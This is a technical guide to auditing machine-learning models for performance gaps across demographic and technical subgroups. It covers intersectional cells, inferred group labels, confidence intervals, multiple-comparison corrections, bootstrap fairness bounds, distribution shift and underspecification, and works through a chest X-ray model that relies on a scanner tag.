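The usual audit compares groups defined by one demographic attribute, such as sex. This needs the least data and covers the differences people most often care about. Comparing groups defined by a combination of attributes can reveal failures that are hidden in the averages for larger groups. Gender Shades found that all three systems had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

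The third option is attribute-by-label cells, where the attribute can also be technical, such as the tag. In the X-ray audit, these choices lead to very different results (assuming that age, like sex, is unrelated to everything else):

| Groups | Patients in each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 500, 500 | 90%, 90% |
| Older women, younger women, older men, younger men | 250 each | 90% in all four |
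| Tagged, untagged | 500, 500 | 90%, 90% |
| Sick with tag, sick without, healthy with, healthy without | 450, 50, 50, 450 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 100% |

An audit that records the right attribute can still miss the failure if it compares only accuracy. Accuracy is the same for tagged and untagged patients because the model's false alarms in one group are as common as its misses in the other. The failure appears only when the auditor also separates patients by diagnosis, for example by comparing sensitivity between the two groups.

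Combining attributes quickly leaves too few records in each group. Ten attributes with two values each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, or about one record per group in a sample of 1,000. If the groups were equally common, about 385 would have no records. Crossing each attribute separately with the diagnosis makes only 40 cells, with an average of 250 records each. This would miss a failure that depends on two attributes together, but it is probably the better first step for technical attributes.

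A cell can be very small even in a large dataset. Yang and colleagues list a chest X-ray dataset with 338,134 training images, of which 574 (0.2%) are in the smallest cell. At that rate, an audit sample of 1,000 would contain about two images from that cell.

### Missing and inferred group labels

Auditors often lack the group labels they need. American credit card and car loan companies, for example, must show that they don't discriminate by race but generally may not require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why such estimates can exaggerate a gap between groups.

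In their example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the measured rates become 100% and 0%, and the gap becomes 100 points.

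Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. Someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B, which gives the correct gap of 40 points. This works because, within each neighbourhood in this example, approval doesn't depend on group. In their second example, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gives 46 and the weighted method gives about 18. An auditor who knows people's neighbourhoods but not their groups can't tell which case applies. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such indirect information generally isn't enough to determine the true gap.

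Random labelling errors have the opposite effect and can make a shortcut look much less serious. Suppose the hospital's records of the tag are wrong for 10% of patients, whatever their diagnosis. Of the 450 sick patients with a tag, 45 now count as untagged, along with 45 of the 50 who really have none. The model flags the first 45 and misses the others, so sensitivity in the "untagged" group appears to be 50% instead of 0%. Even a low error rate in a large group can put many mislabelled patients into a small one, so it is worth checking the labels of the rare cases by hand.

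Patients with no group label should be reported as a separate group. Dropping them is safe only if the model performs equally well on them, which the auditor can check. How to obtain the labels is also an ethical question. Barocas and colleagues prefer asking people about their race or gender to inferring it from their appearance, and note that some people may not want it recorded.

### The metrics

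The harm chosen at the start should determine the main metric. For the hospital, that metric is sensitivity, with the false-positive rate as a check, since a model could find every sick patient by flagging everyone. The auditor should compute both at the threshold the hospital will use, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more of the sick patients in one of them at that threshold.

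How the auditor expresses a gap affects how serious it looks. Barocas and colleagues compare miss rates of 1% and 10%. The difference is nine percentage points, but people in the second group are ten times as likely to be missed. Reporting "99% and 90% correct" hides that tenfold difference, so error rates are usually clearer than success rates.

Groups can also differ in how difficult their cases are. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares each group's performance with the whole population's, after weighting the population so that its mix of cases is similar to the group's. Whether a difference in difficulty excuses a performance gap is a matter of interpretation, which the next section discusses.

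All of these metrics are accurate only if the diagnoses in the audit data are correct. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the audit will count some of the model's errors in that group as correct answers.

### Sample size and confidence intervals

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick patients in the group. If two groups each have n sick patients and a sensitivity of about s, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is roughly

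1.96 × √(2s(1 − s)/n)

With 250 sick patients of each sex and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is about five points. Narrowing it to two points would take about 1,730 sick patients of each sex, or 6,900 records in total.

For the 50 sick patients without a tag, the approximation fails. The model misses all of them, so s is 0 and the formula would give a margin of zero. An exact interval instead finds the highest sensitivity that could plausibly produce 50 misses in a row. Its upper limit solves

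(1 − s)⁵⁰ = 0.025

which gives a 95% interval from 0 to 7%. If the tag agreed with the diagnosis in 99% of records instead of 90%, only five sick patients would lack the tag. Five misses out of five give an interval from 0 to 52%. The auditor would know that the model does worse on these patients than on tagged ones, but not whether it finds half of them or none.

A sample with no mismatched patients can't be used to estimate how the model performs on them, but it does limit how common they are. For a sample of 1,000 patients, solving (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on their share. This bound applies only where the records came from. At a hospital that doesn't use tags, every sick patient would be mismatched.

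At 99% agreement, the hospital would need about 10,000 randomly chosen records to find 50 sick patients without a tag. Searching for such patients deliberately would take less work, and it wouldn't distort the sensitivity estimate for the cell if the auditor picks patients at random within it. Any overall accuracy figure must then weight the cells by their true shares.

The Wald interval, a simple confidence interval based on the normal distribution, is unreliable in small groups. In the simulations of *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 cases and 95.6% with 200. Wilson's interval doesn't shrink to zero width when a model misses every case, and it is often narrower than the exact interval. If a model misses all five cases in a group, the Wilson interval for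 its sensitivity runs from 0 to 43%. For AUC, *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such audits, switches to a different method for groups of 50 or fewer because the standard method's intervals contain the true value too rarely. If some patients have several X-rays, the number of patients matters more than the number of images, since errors on the same patient's images tend to be correlated.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated this limit for comparisons of how often groups receive a favourable decision. If 90% of the population is refused, their test can't show that a group of fewer than 35 people is at a disadvantage, even if every member is refused. They use a Wald test only if at least 30 people in the group, and 30 outside it, received each decision. Otherwise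 they use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. This gives a more reasonable interval, but it can't make up for having too little data.

### Many comparisons at once

If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and the model performs equally well on all of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,024 groups, the auditor should expect about 51 false alarms.

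The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each group. This limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it in a fairly typical medical audit, with Wilson intervals and a comparison of each group with all other patients. But real gaps in small groups rarely pass such a strict test.

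The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first.

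### Bounding and flagging groups with the bootstrap

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods for auditing many overlapping groups together. They need only the model's predictions and the true labels on held-out data. For each group G, they define the disparity as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

where L measures performance on one case and θ is a target. To audit sensitivity, G contains only sick patients, L is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise, and θ could be the sensitivity for all sick patients. An auditor can then ask for three kinds of result:

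| Result | Claim about each group | Error that the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | The disparity is no lower than a stated value | The chance that any of the bounds is wrong |
| Certificate | The disparity is within the tolerance | The chance that any of the certificates is false |
| Flag | The disparity exceeds the tolerance | The expected share of flags that are false |

The bounds rely on the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data:

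1. Draw as many records as the audit contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and see how far it has moved from the original estimate.
3. Scale these movements by group size, since small groups vary more, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. For 95% bounds, let t be the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below.
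5. Subtract a margin based on t from each group's estimated disparity.

Because t comes from the largest movement across groups in each bootstrap sample, the bounds hold for all groups at once. The bootstrap can be less conservative than Bonferroni because it accounts for the tendency of estimates for overlapping groups to move together.

If p is a group's share of the data, the simplest version has a margin of t/p², which is 100 times as large for a group with 1% of the records as for one with 10%. Cherian and Candès therefore recommend a version whose margin is tσ/√p for all groups above a minimum size, where σ is the standard deviation of L over all the data. With that version, the 1% group's margin is only about three times the 10% group's.

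To certify that a group's performance is adequate, the method assumes that the group's disparity is outside the tolerance and issues a certificate only if the data contradict this. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead certify a model as fair when the data are compatible with zero disparity. This rule is risky for small groups. If the model finds three of five sick patients in a group, the exact confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 95%. That interval includes the 90% sensitivity the model achieves elsewhere, so the group would pass even though the model might be missing most of its sick patients.

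To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They accept a weaker guarantee for flags because a false flag usually does less harm than a false certificate. They tried the method on records of 6,781 people from COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

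These guarantees become exact only as samples grow very large. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 records and 90.5% with 1,600. Tang, Xie and colleagues tested the bootstrap with 2,000 to 8,000 records and found that its 95% regions held only 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for their own method, which avoids resampling. They were promoting that method and used at most ten groups, but their results are still a reason to treat borderline findings with caution.

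### From groups to distribution shifts

Choosing a group amounts to giving its members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. Cherian and Candès extend their method by allowing any weights that aren't negative. If h is the weight of each case, the disparity becomes

ε(h) = E[(L − θ)h] / E[h]

which is the disparity in a population where cases with high weights are more common. An auditor can list several such populations and bound the disparity in all of them at once, using the same bootstrap. Cherian and Candès also prove a version for infinitely many smooth weightings of the inputs. Their example is a self-driving car whose developer wants to know which new environments would be harmful, rather than only how bad the worst one could be.

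The X-ray audit can use this to estimate how accurate the model would be if the tag were no longer associated with the disease. Giving each of the 100 mismatched patients a weight of 9 lowers the estimated accuracy to 50%, the same as in the population, with a margin of error of about five points. At 99% agreement, each of the ten mismatched patients would need a weight of 99, and the margin would grow to about 16 points.

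The calculation requires a record of the tag, and it assumes that the new patients in each cell resemble the old ones. It also can't make up for cases missing from the audit data. If the sample had no mismatched patients, the model would appear 100% accurate under every weighting.

### Reporting the audit

The report should state the intended use, the source of the data, and the groups, metrics and tolerance the auditor chose before seeing the results. For each group, it should give the number of sick and healthy patients and the error rates with their intervals. It should also list the groups that were too small to assess, because readers may otherwise assume they passed. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for fairness measures that reward developers for gathering more data, whereas letting untested groups pass rewards them for gathering less.

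The auditor should also disclose how many comparisons they made, including any they left out of the report, since a correction for 20 groups is too weak if the auditor looked at 200. Publishing the data and code, as the newsroom ProPublica did for its COMPAS investigation, lets others repeat the analysis. Medical records usually can't be public, but the hospital can publish the counts for each attribute-by-label cell. Readers could then see whether the X-ray audit was based on 50 sick patients without a tag or only five.

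## What a performance gap shows, and what its absence does not

A model can rely entirely on a shortcut and still perform equally well for every group in an audit. It can also perform worse for some groups without using any shortcut.

### The X-ray audit before and after the data change

The hospital's 1,000 audit patients are half women and half men, and the model flags everyone who has a tag. The table compares its results on these patients with its results after two possible changes. In the first, the tag becomes unrelated to the disease everywhere, for example because the hospital starts assigning patients to scanners at random. In the second, this happens only in clinics that treat women. In both cases, half the patients of each sex still have tags and half are still sick.

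| Group | Measure | At the audit | Tag unrelated to disease everywhere | Tag unrelated only in women's clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Men | Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Women | Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Men | Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Tagged | Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Untagged | Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Tagged | Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
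| Untagged | Sensitivity | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the last two rows reveal the problem at the time of the audit, and only they stay the same afterwards.

If the tag becomes unrelated to the disease everywhere, the model does no better than a coin toss, but the gap between women and men is still zero. If the change affects only women's clinics, a gap of 40 points appears. No earlier audit by sex could have predicted this, because the model treats women and men identically and the tag was equally reliable for both. If only the men's clinics had changed, men would have had the worse results.

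The model is right about a patient exactly when the tag matches the disease, so the accuracy gap between the sexes is the difference between how often the tag matches in women and in men. The gap measures how evenly the shortcut works across the sexes, not how much the model depends on it. Comparing the shares of women and men the model flags would be even less informative, because it flags 50% of each sex in all three situations.

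### What an audit does guarantee

An audit does support a prediction about new data if only the sizes of the groups change. Let e_g be the model's error rate in group g and β_g the group's share of patients in use. If the patients within each group are like those in the audit, then

error in use = Σ β_g e_g ≤ the largest e_g

The shares add up to 1, so the new error rate is a weighted average of the audited ones, and an average can't exceed its largest component. For example, if a model is wrong about 8% of men and 12% of women, its error rate will be 11.6% at a hospital where 90% of patients are women, and no mix of men and women can push it above 12%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same fact to replace an infinite set of possible populations with one number, the error in the worst group.

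The guarantee covers only what *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) calls subpopulation shift, in which the group shares change but the patients within each group stay the same. When the groups are women and men, both changes to the X-ray data break this assumption. The audit found an error rate of 10% for each sex, so the overall rate would stay at 10% if only the mix of women and men changed. Instead, the mix stayed the same, while the share of mismatched patients rose from 10% to 50% among women and, in one case, also rose among men.

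If the groups are attribute-by-label cells, the assumption holds for both changes, because only the sizes of the cells differ. The guarantee is then correct but allows an error rate of up to 100%, because the tag model is wrong about every patient in two of the cells. A model that used only the true sign would be wrong about 20% of patients in every cell, so its error rate would be 20% for any mix of cells. The tag model would do better in an audit by sex, with 90% accuracy against 80%, but the sign model would do better in an audit by cell.

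The difference can be large for real networks too. Sagawa and colleagues trained a bird classifier that was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate in its worst cell. Their classifier for hair colour in celebrity photographs was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate in its worst cell. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a similar worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for standard training on the same bird dataset. An auditor who did not know how the proportions of the cells might change would have to quote the lower figures.

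Training can also minimise the worst group's error directly. In the 2019 experiments, this alone helped little on the celebrity photographs because the networks had memorised the training images, which is also why upweighting fails in large models. With early stopping as well, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% for birds and 88.3% for hair colour, while average accuracy fell to 93.2% and 91.8%.

The guarantee applies to true error rates, and an audit only estimates them. If the sign model were wrong about 10 of the 50 patients in a small cell, the Wilson interval for its error rate would run from 11% to 33%. The hospital could promise only that the error rate is at most 33%, and with slightly less confidence after checking four cells. The guarantee also fails for AUC, because the combined AUC also compares patients from different groups with each other. It can be higher than either group's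 own AUC, as in the pneumonia study, or lower than both.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) allows the groups themselves to change, and derives bounds on how much a fairness gap can grow if the data move by no more than a stated amount. One result covers gaps in how often a model flags each group, when patients' features change but the risk for any given set of features doesn't. Such gaps are potentially most sensitive when a group's flag rate is close to 50%, as it is for the X-ray model. But that result doesn't apply when the tag's link to disease changes, because this alters the risk itself. A patient with a tag and no sign has a 69% chance of disease in the skewed sample and 20% once the tag is unrelated to the disease.

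*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers guarantees that hold over a range of demographic compositions, even if nobody knows the composition in advance. Such guarantees are useful when a clinic's mix of patients may change, but they wouldn't help here, because the proportions of women and men stay the same.

### When the data contain no mismatched cases

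The X-ray model uses the tag because the tag predicts more accurately than the sign in the sample. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that a model without the shortcut would do worse on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions doctors had judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't in the image, so ignoring them would have reduced the classifier's accuracy.

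Their main concern is a different failure, in which the shortcut and the intended rule do equally well. Suppose the hospital buys better scanners, so that the sign appears in every sick patient and no healthy one, and its data contain no mismatched patients. A model could flag patients with the sign, patients with the tag, or only those with both. All three rules give the same answer for every patient, so their error rates are zero in every group an auditor could define. They would give different answers only for sick patients without a tag and healthy patients with one. The data contain no such patients, which statisticians call a lack of positivity.

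If the sign were right only 80% of the time, a score of 100% would show that the model used something else. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the model had used the tag or a real feature of the disease that nobody had noticed.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data but follow different rules. They use epidemic forecasting as an example. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a β of 0.7 with 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2, so early case counts fit both equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second.

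D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens with neural networks by training the same systems many times. They changed only arbitrary choices, mainly the random seed, which determines things like a network's starting weights. They then compared the models on held-out data and on stress tests, which probe for a specific weakness.

| Task | Models | Result on held-out data | Result on the stress test |
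|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | On pixelated images, 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Judging whether sentences have similar meanings | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same correlation with occupations: 0.3 to 0.7 |
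| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 10 | Little variation in AUC | More variation in AUC on a type of camera absent from training |
| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision–recall score | Lower and more varied scores after the researchers changed the recorded times of day and removed some blood tests |

Held-out accuracy gave little indication of which models relied on gender. Its correlation with that reliance was 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for sentence similarity, neither clearly different from zero. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without timestamps, and so without the time of day, did just as well on held-out data as one trained with them.

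Another stress test was a subgroup audit. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and measured each copy's accuracy by skin type. Some copies had larger accuracy gaps between skin types than others, so whether the classifier passed an audit could have depended on the random seed. Small samples could explain most of this variation, although probably not for one skin type with 798 images (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. They conclude that such results apply to an individual trained model and not to the method that produced it. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the training data haven't changed.

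These models are from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the variation may differ in current systems. But any network trained on the same patients, however capable, would get no evidence about which rule is right when the tag and the sign disagree, because those cells are empty.

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that held-out accuracy can be a poor guide even for choosing between models. They trained six networks to classify the gender of faces from data in which hair colour was associated with gender. Average accuracy was 99.13% on held-out faces but 28.34% when the association changed, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The network with the lowest held-out accuracy came second on the changed data. But the held-out scores differed by only about one point, so they were already a weak basis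 for ranking the networks.

A few mismatched cases may not help much if developers have already used them to choose a model. Delzer and Bender chose among corrected models by their accuracy across groups, using validation sets with only two images in each rare group. This accuracy consistently overestimated how well the models would do on new images, and for one hair-colour task it led them to choose a worse model than they could have. They point out that an extensive search may find a model that gets both images right by luck. If 20 models each had an independent 50% chance on each image, the probability that at least one got both right would be 99.7%. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer has already used the audit cases to select the model.

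### Why the best possible model can have a gap

Performance gaps between groups are common. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compared each of 17 recorded groups with all other patients for a model that detects an enlarged heart, and found significant differences in sensitivity for 6 groups and in accuracy for 8. Such a gap needn't come from a shortcut, as Brown and colleagues found for acne.

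Pfohl, Harris and colleagues explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* why even the best possible predictor can perform unequally across groups. Such a predictor outputs the true probability of disease given all the patient data it receives. They describe four basic ways in which groups can differ and call each one a "shift", meaning a difference between groups rather than a change over time.

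| Type | What differs between the groups | What is the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients' features | The risk for patients with the same features | One group has more borderline cases |
| Outcome shift | The risk for patients with the same features | The features | Something nobody recorded raises one group's risk |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | What the disease looks like | Older patients are sick more often |
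| Presentation shift | What the disease looks like | How common it is | The sign is fainter in one group |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to heart disease. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the features, as when a disease produces a sign on an X-ray. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

Label shift alone can cause a large gap. Imagine a hospital that doesn't use tags, where half the older patients but only 10% of the younger ones are sick. The sign still appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age. Among patients with the sign, the risk is 80% for older patients and 31% for younger ones. At a threshold of 50%, the most accurate model flags only older patients who have the sign. Its sensitivity is 80% for older patients and 0% for younger ones, although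 it uses no shortcut and its predicted risks are correct.

Withholding the patient's age from the model would close this gap but make its risk estimates wrong for both groups. If the two age groups are the same size, the model gives everyone with the sign a risk of 63% and flags them all. Sensitivity is then 80% and the false-positive rate 20% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds. But a risk of 63% is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. Pfohl and colleagues show that, under label shift, the best model without group information has equal error rates but misstates the groups' risks, while the best model with group information states the risks correctly but has unequal error rates.

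The hospital could instead keep the correct risks and lower the threshold to 30%. The model would then flag everyone with the sign and find 80% of sick patients in both groups. Of every 100 younger patients, it would flag 8 who are sick and 18 who are healthy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with an unnecessary scan, and no fairness measure can determine whether it is.

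Presentation shift can be harder to deal with. If the sign appeared in 80% of sick men but 60% of sick women, a model that read every X-ray perfectly would still find a smaller share of the sick women than of the sick men. Collecting more X-rays wouldn't change this, though a different kind of scan might. The gap would harm women just as much as one caused by a shortcut, so ruling out a shortcut doesn't make a gap acceptable.

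### When selection makes the audit invalid

So far, the explanation has assumed that the audit data represent the patients the model will meet. Selection bias can make a gap appear or disappear. Let Z be the model's inputs, Y the diagnosis, and S = 1 mean that a patient entered the data. Then

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | Z, S = 1) × P(S = 1 | Z) / P(S = 1 | Z, Y)

The left side is the risk in the population, and the first term on the right is the risk a model learns from the data. They are equal if sick and healthy patients with the same inputs are equally likely to enter the data.

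Among patients with a tag but no sign, the X-ray sample includes all the sick ones but only one in nine of the healthy ones. In the population, 20% of these patients are sick, so the chance of entering the sample is 0.2 + 0.8/9, or about 0.29. Their risk in the sample is 69%, and multiplying that by 0.29 gives the true risk of 20%. The hospital can make this correction only if it knows the chances of entering the sample.

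Selection can also hide a difference between groups. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, sick people enter the data with probability 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other, while healthy people enter with probability 0.8 in both. Suppose the first group is men and the second is women. Of the patients with a true risk of 50% who enter the data, 38% of the men and 24% of the women are sick. A model that predicts those figures will look perfectly calibrated for both sexes in an audit of the same data. In the population, it underestimates risk for both sexes, and more so for women.

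The effect of selection on a model depends on what determines which patients enter the data. If the chance of entering depends only on patients' features or only on their group, the best predictor for each group remains the best in the population. If it depends only on the diagnosis, the predicted risks will be wrong, but a given predicted risk will be wrong by the same amount in every group. If it depends on the diagnosis together with the group or the features, neither result holds in general. Auditors can't tell which case applies from the data alone, because the data exclude the patients who were left out. They need to find out how the hospital collected its records.

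### Comparing groups after weighting

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual audit, to test whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap. For a group a, the auditor does the following:

1. Choose a control variable V, such as the patients' features or their diagnosis, based on a stated assumption about how the groups differ.
2. Estimate P(A = a | V), the probability that a patient with that value of V belongs to the group.
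3. Calculate the model's performance on all patients, using these probabilities as weights. The result, M_a, is the performance in a population with the same mix of V as the group.
4. Subtract it from the group's actual performance: T_a = performance in group a − M_a.

If T_a is close to zero, the mix of V accounts for the difference. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for clear cases and 60% accurate for borderline ones in every group. A group with 20% borderline cases has an accuracy of 88%, while a group with 50% has an accuracy of 77.5%. Weighting the whole population to contain 50% borderline cases also gives 77.5%, so T_a is zero for the second group.

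The right variable to control for depends on the causal assumption. For a model that doesn't use group membership, controlling for the features removes the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the diagnosis removes it under label shift. Neither control is enough under outcome or presentation shift. If the model is the best possible predictor for each group, controlling for its predicted risk removes the gap in all four cases.

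The researchers also tried the method on census data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the groups' features accounted for much of the variation in performance. When it predicted whether people had public health insurance, the features generally didn't account for the gaps, and using people's race or ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded features but different racial or ethnic backgrounds were not equally likely to have public insurance.

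Pfohl and colleagues warn that a very poor model can also produce a value of zero, because the method can't always distinguish a badly fitted model from a group with harder cases. In the X-ray example, after the tag becomes unreliable in women's clinics, an auditor could control for each patient's combination of tag and diagnosis. The 40-point gap would then disappear, because the model is equally accurate for women and men within each of the four combinations. This result correctly identifies the tag as the source of the gap, but the model still misses half of all sick women.

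Controlling for features is also uninformative if they reveal which group a patient belongs to. If a scan reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, an audit of the results for women gives women weights close to 1 and men weights close to 0. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the same women, so T_a is close to zero however badly the model performs for them. Auditors of medical images should therefore control for a few specific features, chosen for a stated reason, instead of the whole image.

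### Accuracy gaps as a sign of skewed training data

An auditor who finds a gap may suspect that the training data included too few people from the group with worse results. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) tests whether an accuracy gap is good evidence of this and develops an alternative that outside auditors can use.

The auditor trains a "shadow model" on representative data, using the same algorithm and the same number of examples as the audited model. The auditor then uses a simple classifier to tell the two models apart from their accuracy on batches of test cases. If women were rare in the audited model's training data, that model should differ from the shadow model in one direction for women and in the other for men. The classifier will then be more successful for one sex than the other. To find out how large a difference can arise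 by chance, the auditor repeats the comparison with models that all had representative training data. The method works best when models overfit, meaning they do better on cases close to their training examples.

Juarez and colleagues compared this with a naive audit that looks only for a large accuracy gap. In one task, models predicted people's income from census data, and representative training data would have been half men and half women. The last two columns give the share of models trained on skewed data that each audit detected when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of models trained on representative data.

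| Men in training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Detected by accuracy gap | Detected by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 10% | 98% |
| 90% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 0% | 41% |
| 70% | 76.7% | 80.3% | 0% | 24% |
| 60% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 0% | 15% |

Models trained only on men were almost equally accurate for both sexes. The largest gap, about four points, occurred when the training data were closest to balanced, and it favoured women, who were still the minority. An auditor who took the gap as a sign of under-representation would have concluded that the data contained too few men.

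The naive audit's detection rates are harder to interpret. As the training data approach an even split, the skewed models should become harder to distinguish from the representative ones, and any audit should do about as well as guessing, which gives an AUC near 50%. Instead, the naive audit's AUC fell from 61% for models trained only on men to 0% for those trained on 60% men. Something besides the sex ratio may have differed between the models being compared. The accuracy figures for men and women don't depend on that comparison and are enough to show that the gap was misleading.

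The accuracy gap was a much better guide for photographs of faces. Models that learned to recognise gender only from white people's faces were 85.0% accurate for white people and 79.1% accurate for everyone else. The naive audit detected 99% of them, while the new method detected 64%. On another set of faces, where the training data included only young people, both audits detected nearly all the skewed models. So an accuracy gap can be a good sign of under-representation when the missing group is also harder to classify, but an auditor usually can't assume this in advance.

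Juarez and colleagues define under-representation as a change in a group's share of the data while the cases within the group stay the same. The guarantee about group shares requires the same assumption, and a skew within groups breaks it here too. The hospital's X-ray sample is half women and half men, so a test for under-representation by sex would find nothing wrong, even though the sample under-represents mismatched patients. In principle, an auditor could test for their absence in the same way, but only if someone had recorded which X-rays have tags.

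## Finding attributes and groups that nobody recorded

An audit covers only the attributes the auditor supplies. If the hospital had recorded only age and sex, it would have found 90% accuracy in every group and had no reason to look further. To extend the list, auditors can search the dataset for attributes that would make good shortcuts, which requires recorded values but no trained model. They can also look for groups of cases where the model does badly. This works without a record of the attribute, but only if the data include cases that the model gets wrong.

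### Measuring which attributes could become shortcuts

Hospitals record many attributes that nobody thinks to audit, such as an image's dimensions or the year it was taken. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method that ranks such attributes by their utility and detectability.

Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

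utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the X-ray sample, half the patients are sick, so the uncertainty about a diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing whether the X-ray has a tag reduces it to 0.47 bits, which gives the tag a utility of 0.53. The true sign has a utility of 0.28, and the patient's sex has a utility of 0. (G-AUDIT also rescales the values and corrects them for chance.)

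An attribute can have high utility and still be harmless if it leaves no trace in the input. Detectability measures how well a model can read the attribute from the input:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Train a model on all parts but one to predict the attribute from the input, then use it to predict the attribute in the remaining part.
3. Repeat this until every case has a prediction.
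4. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and actual values.

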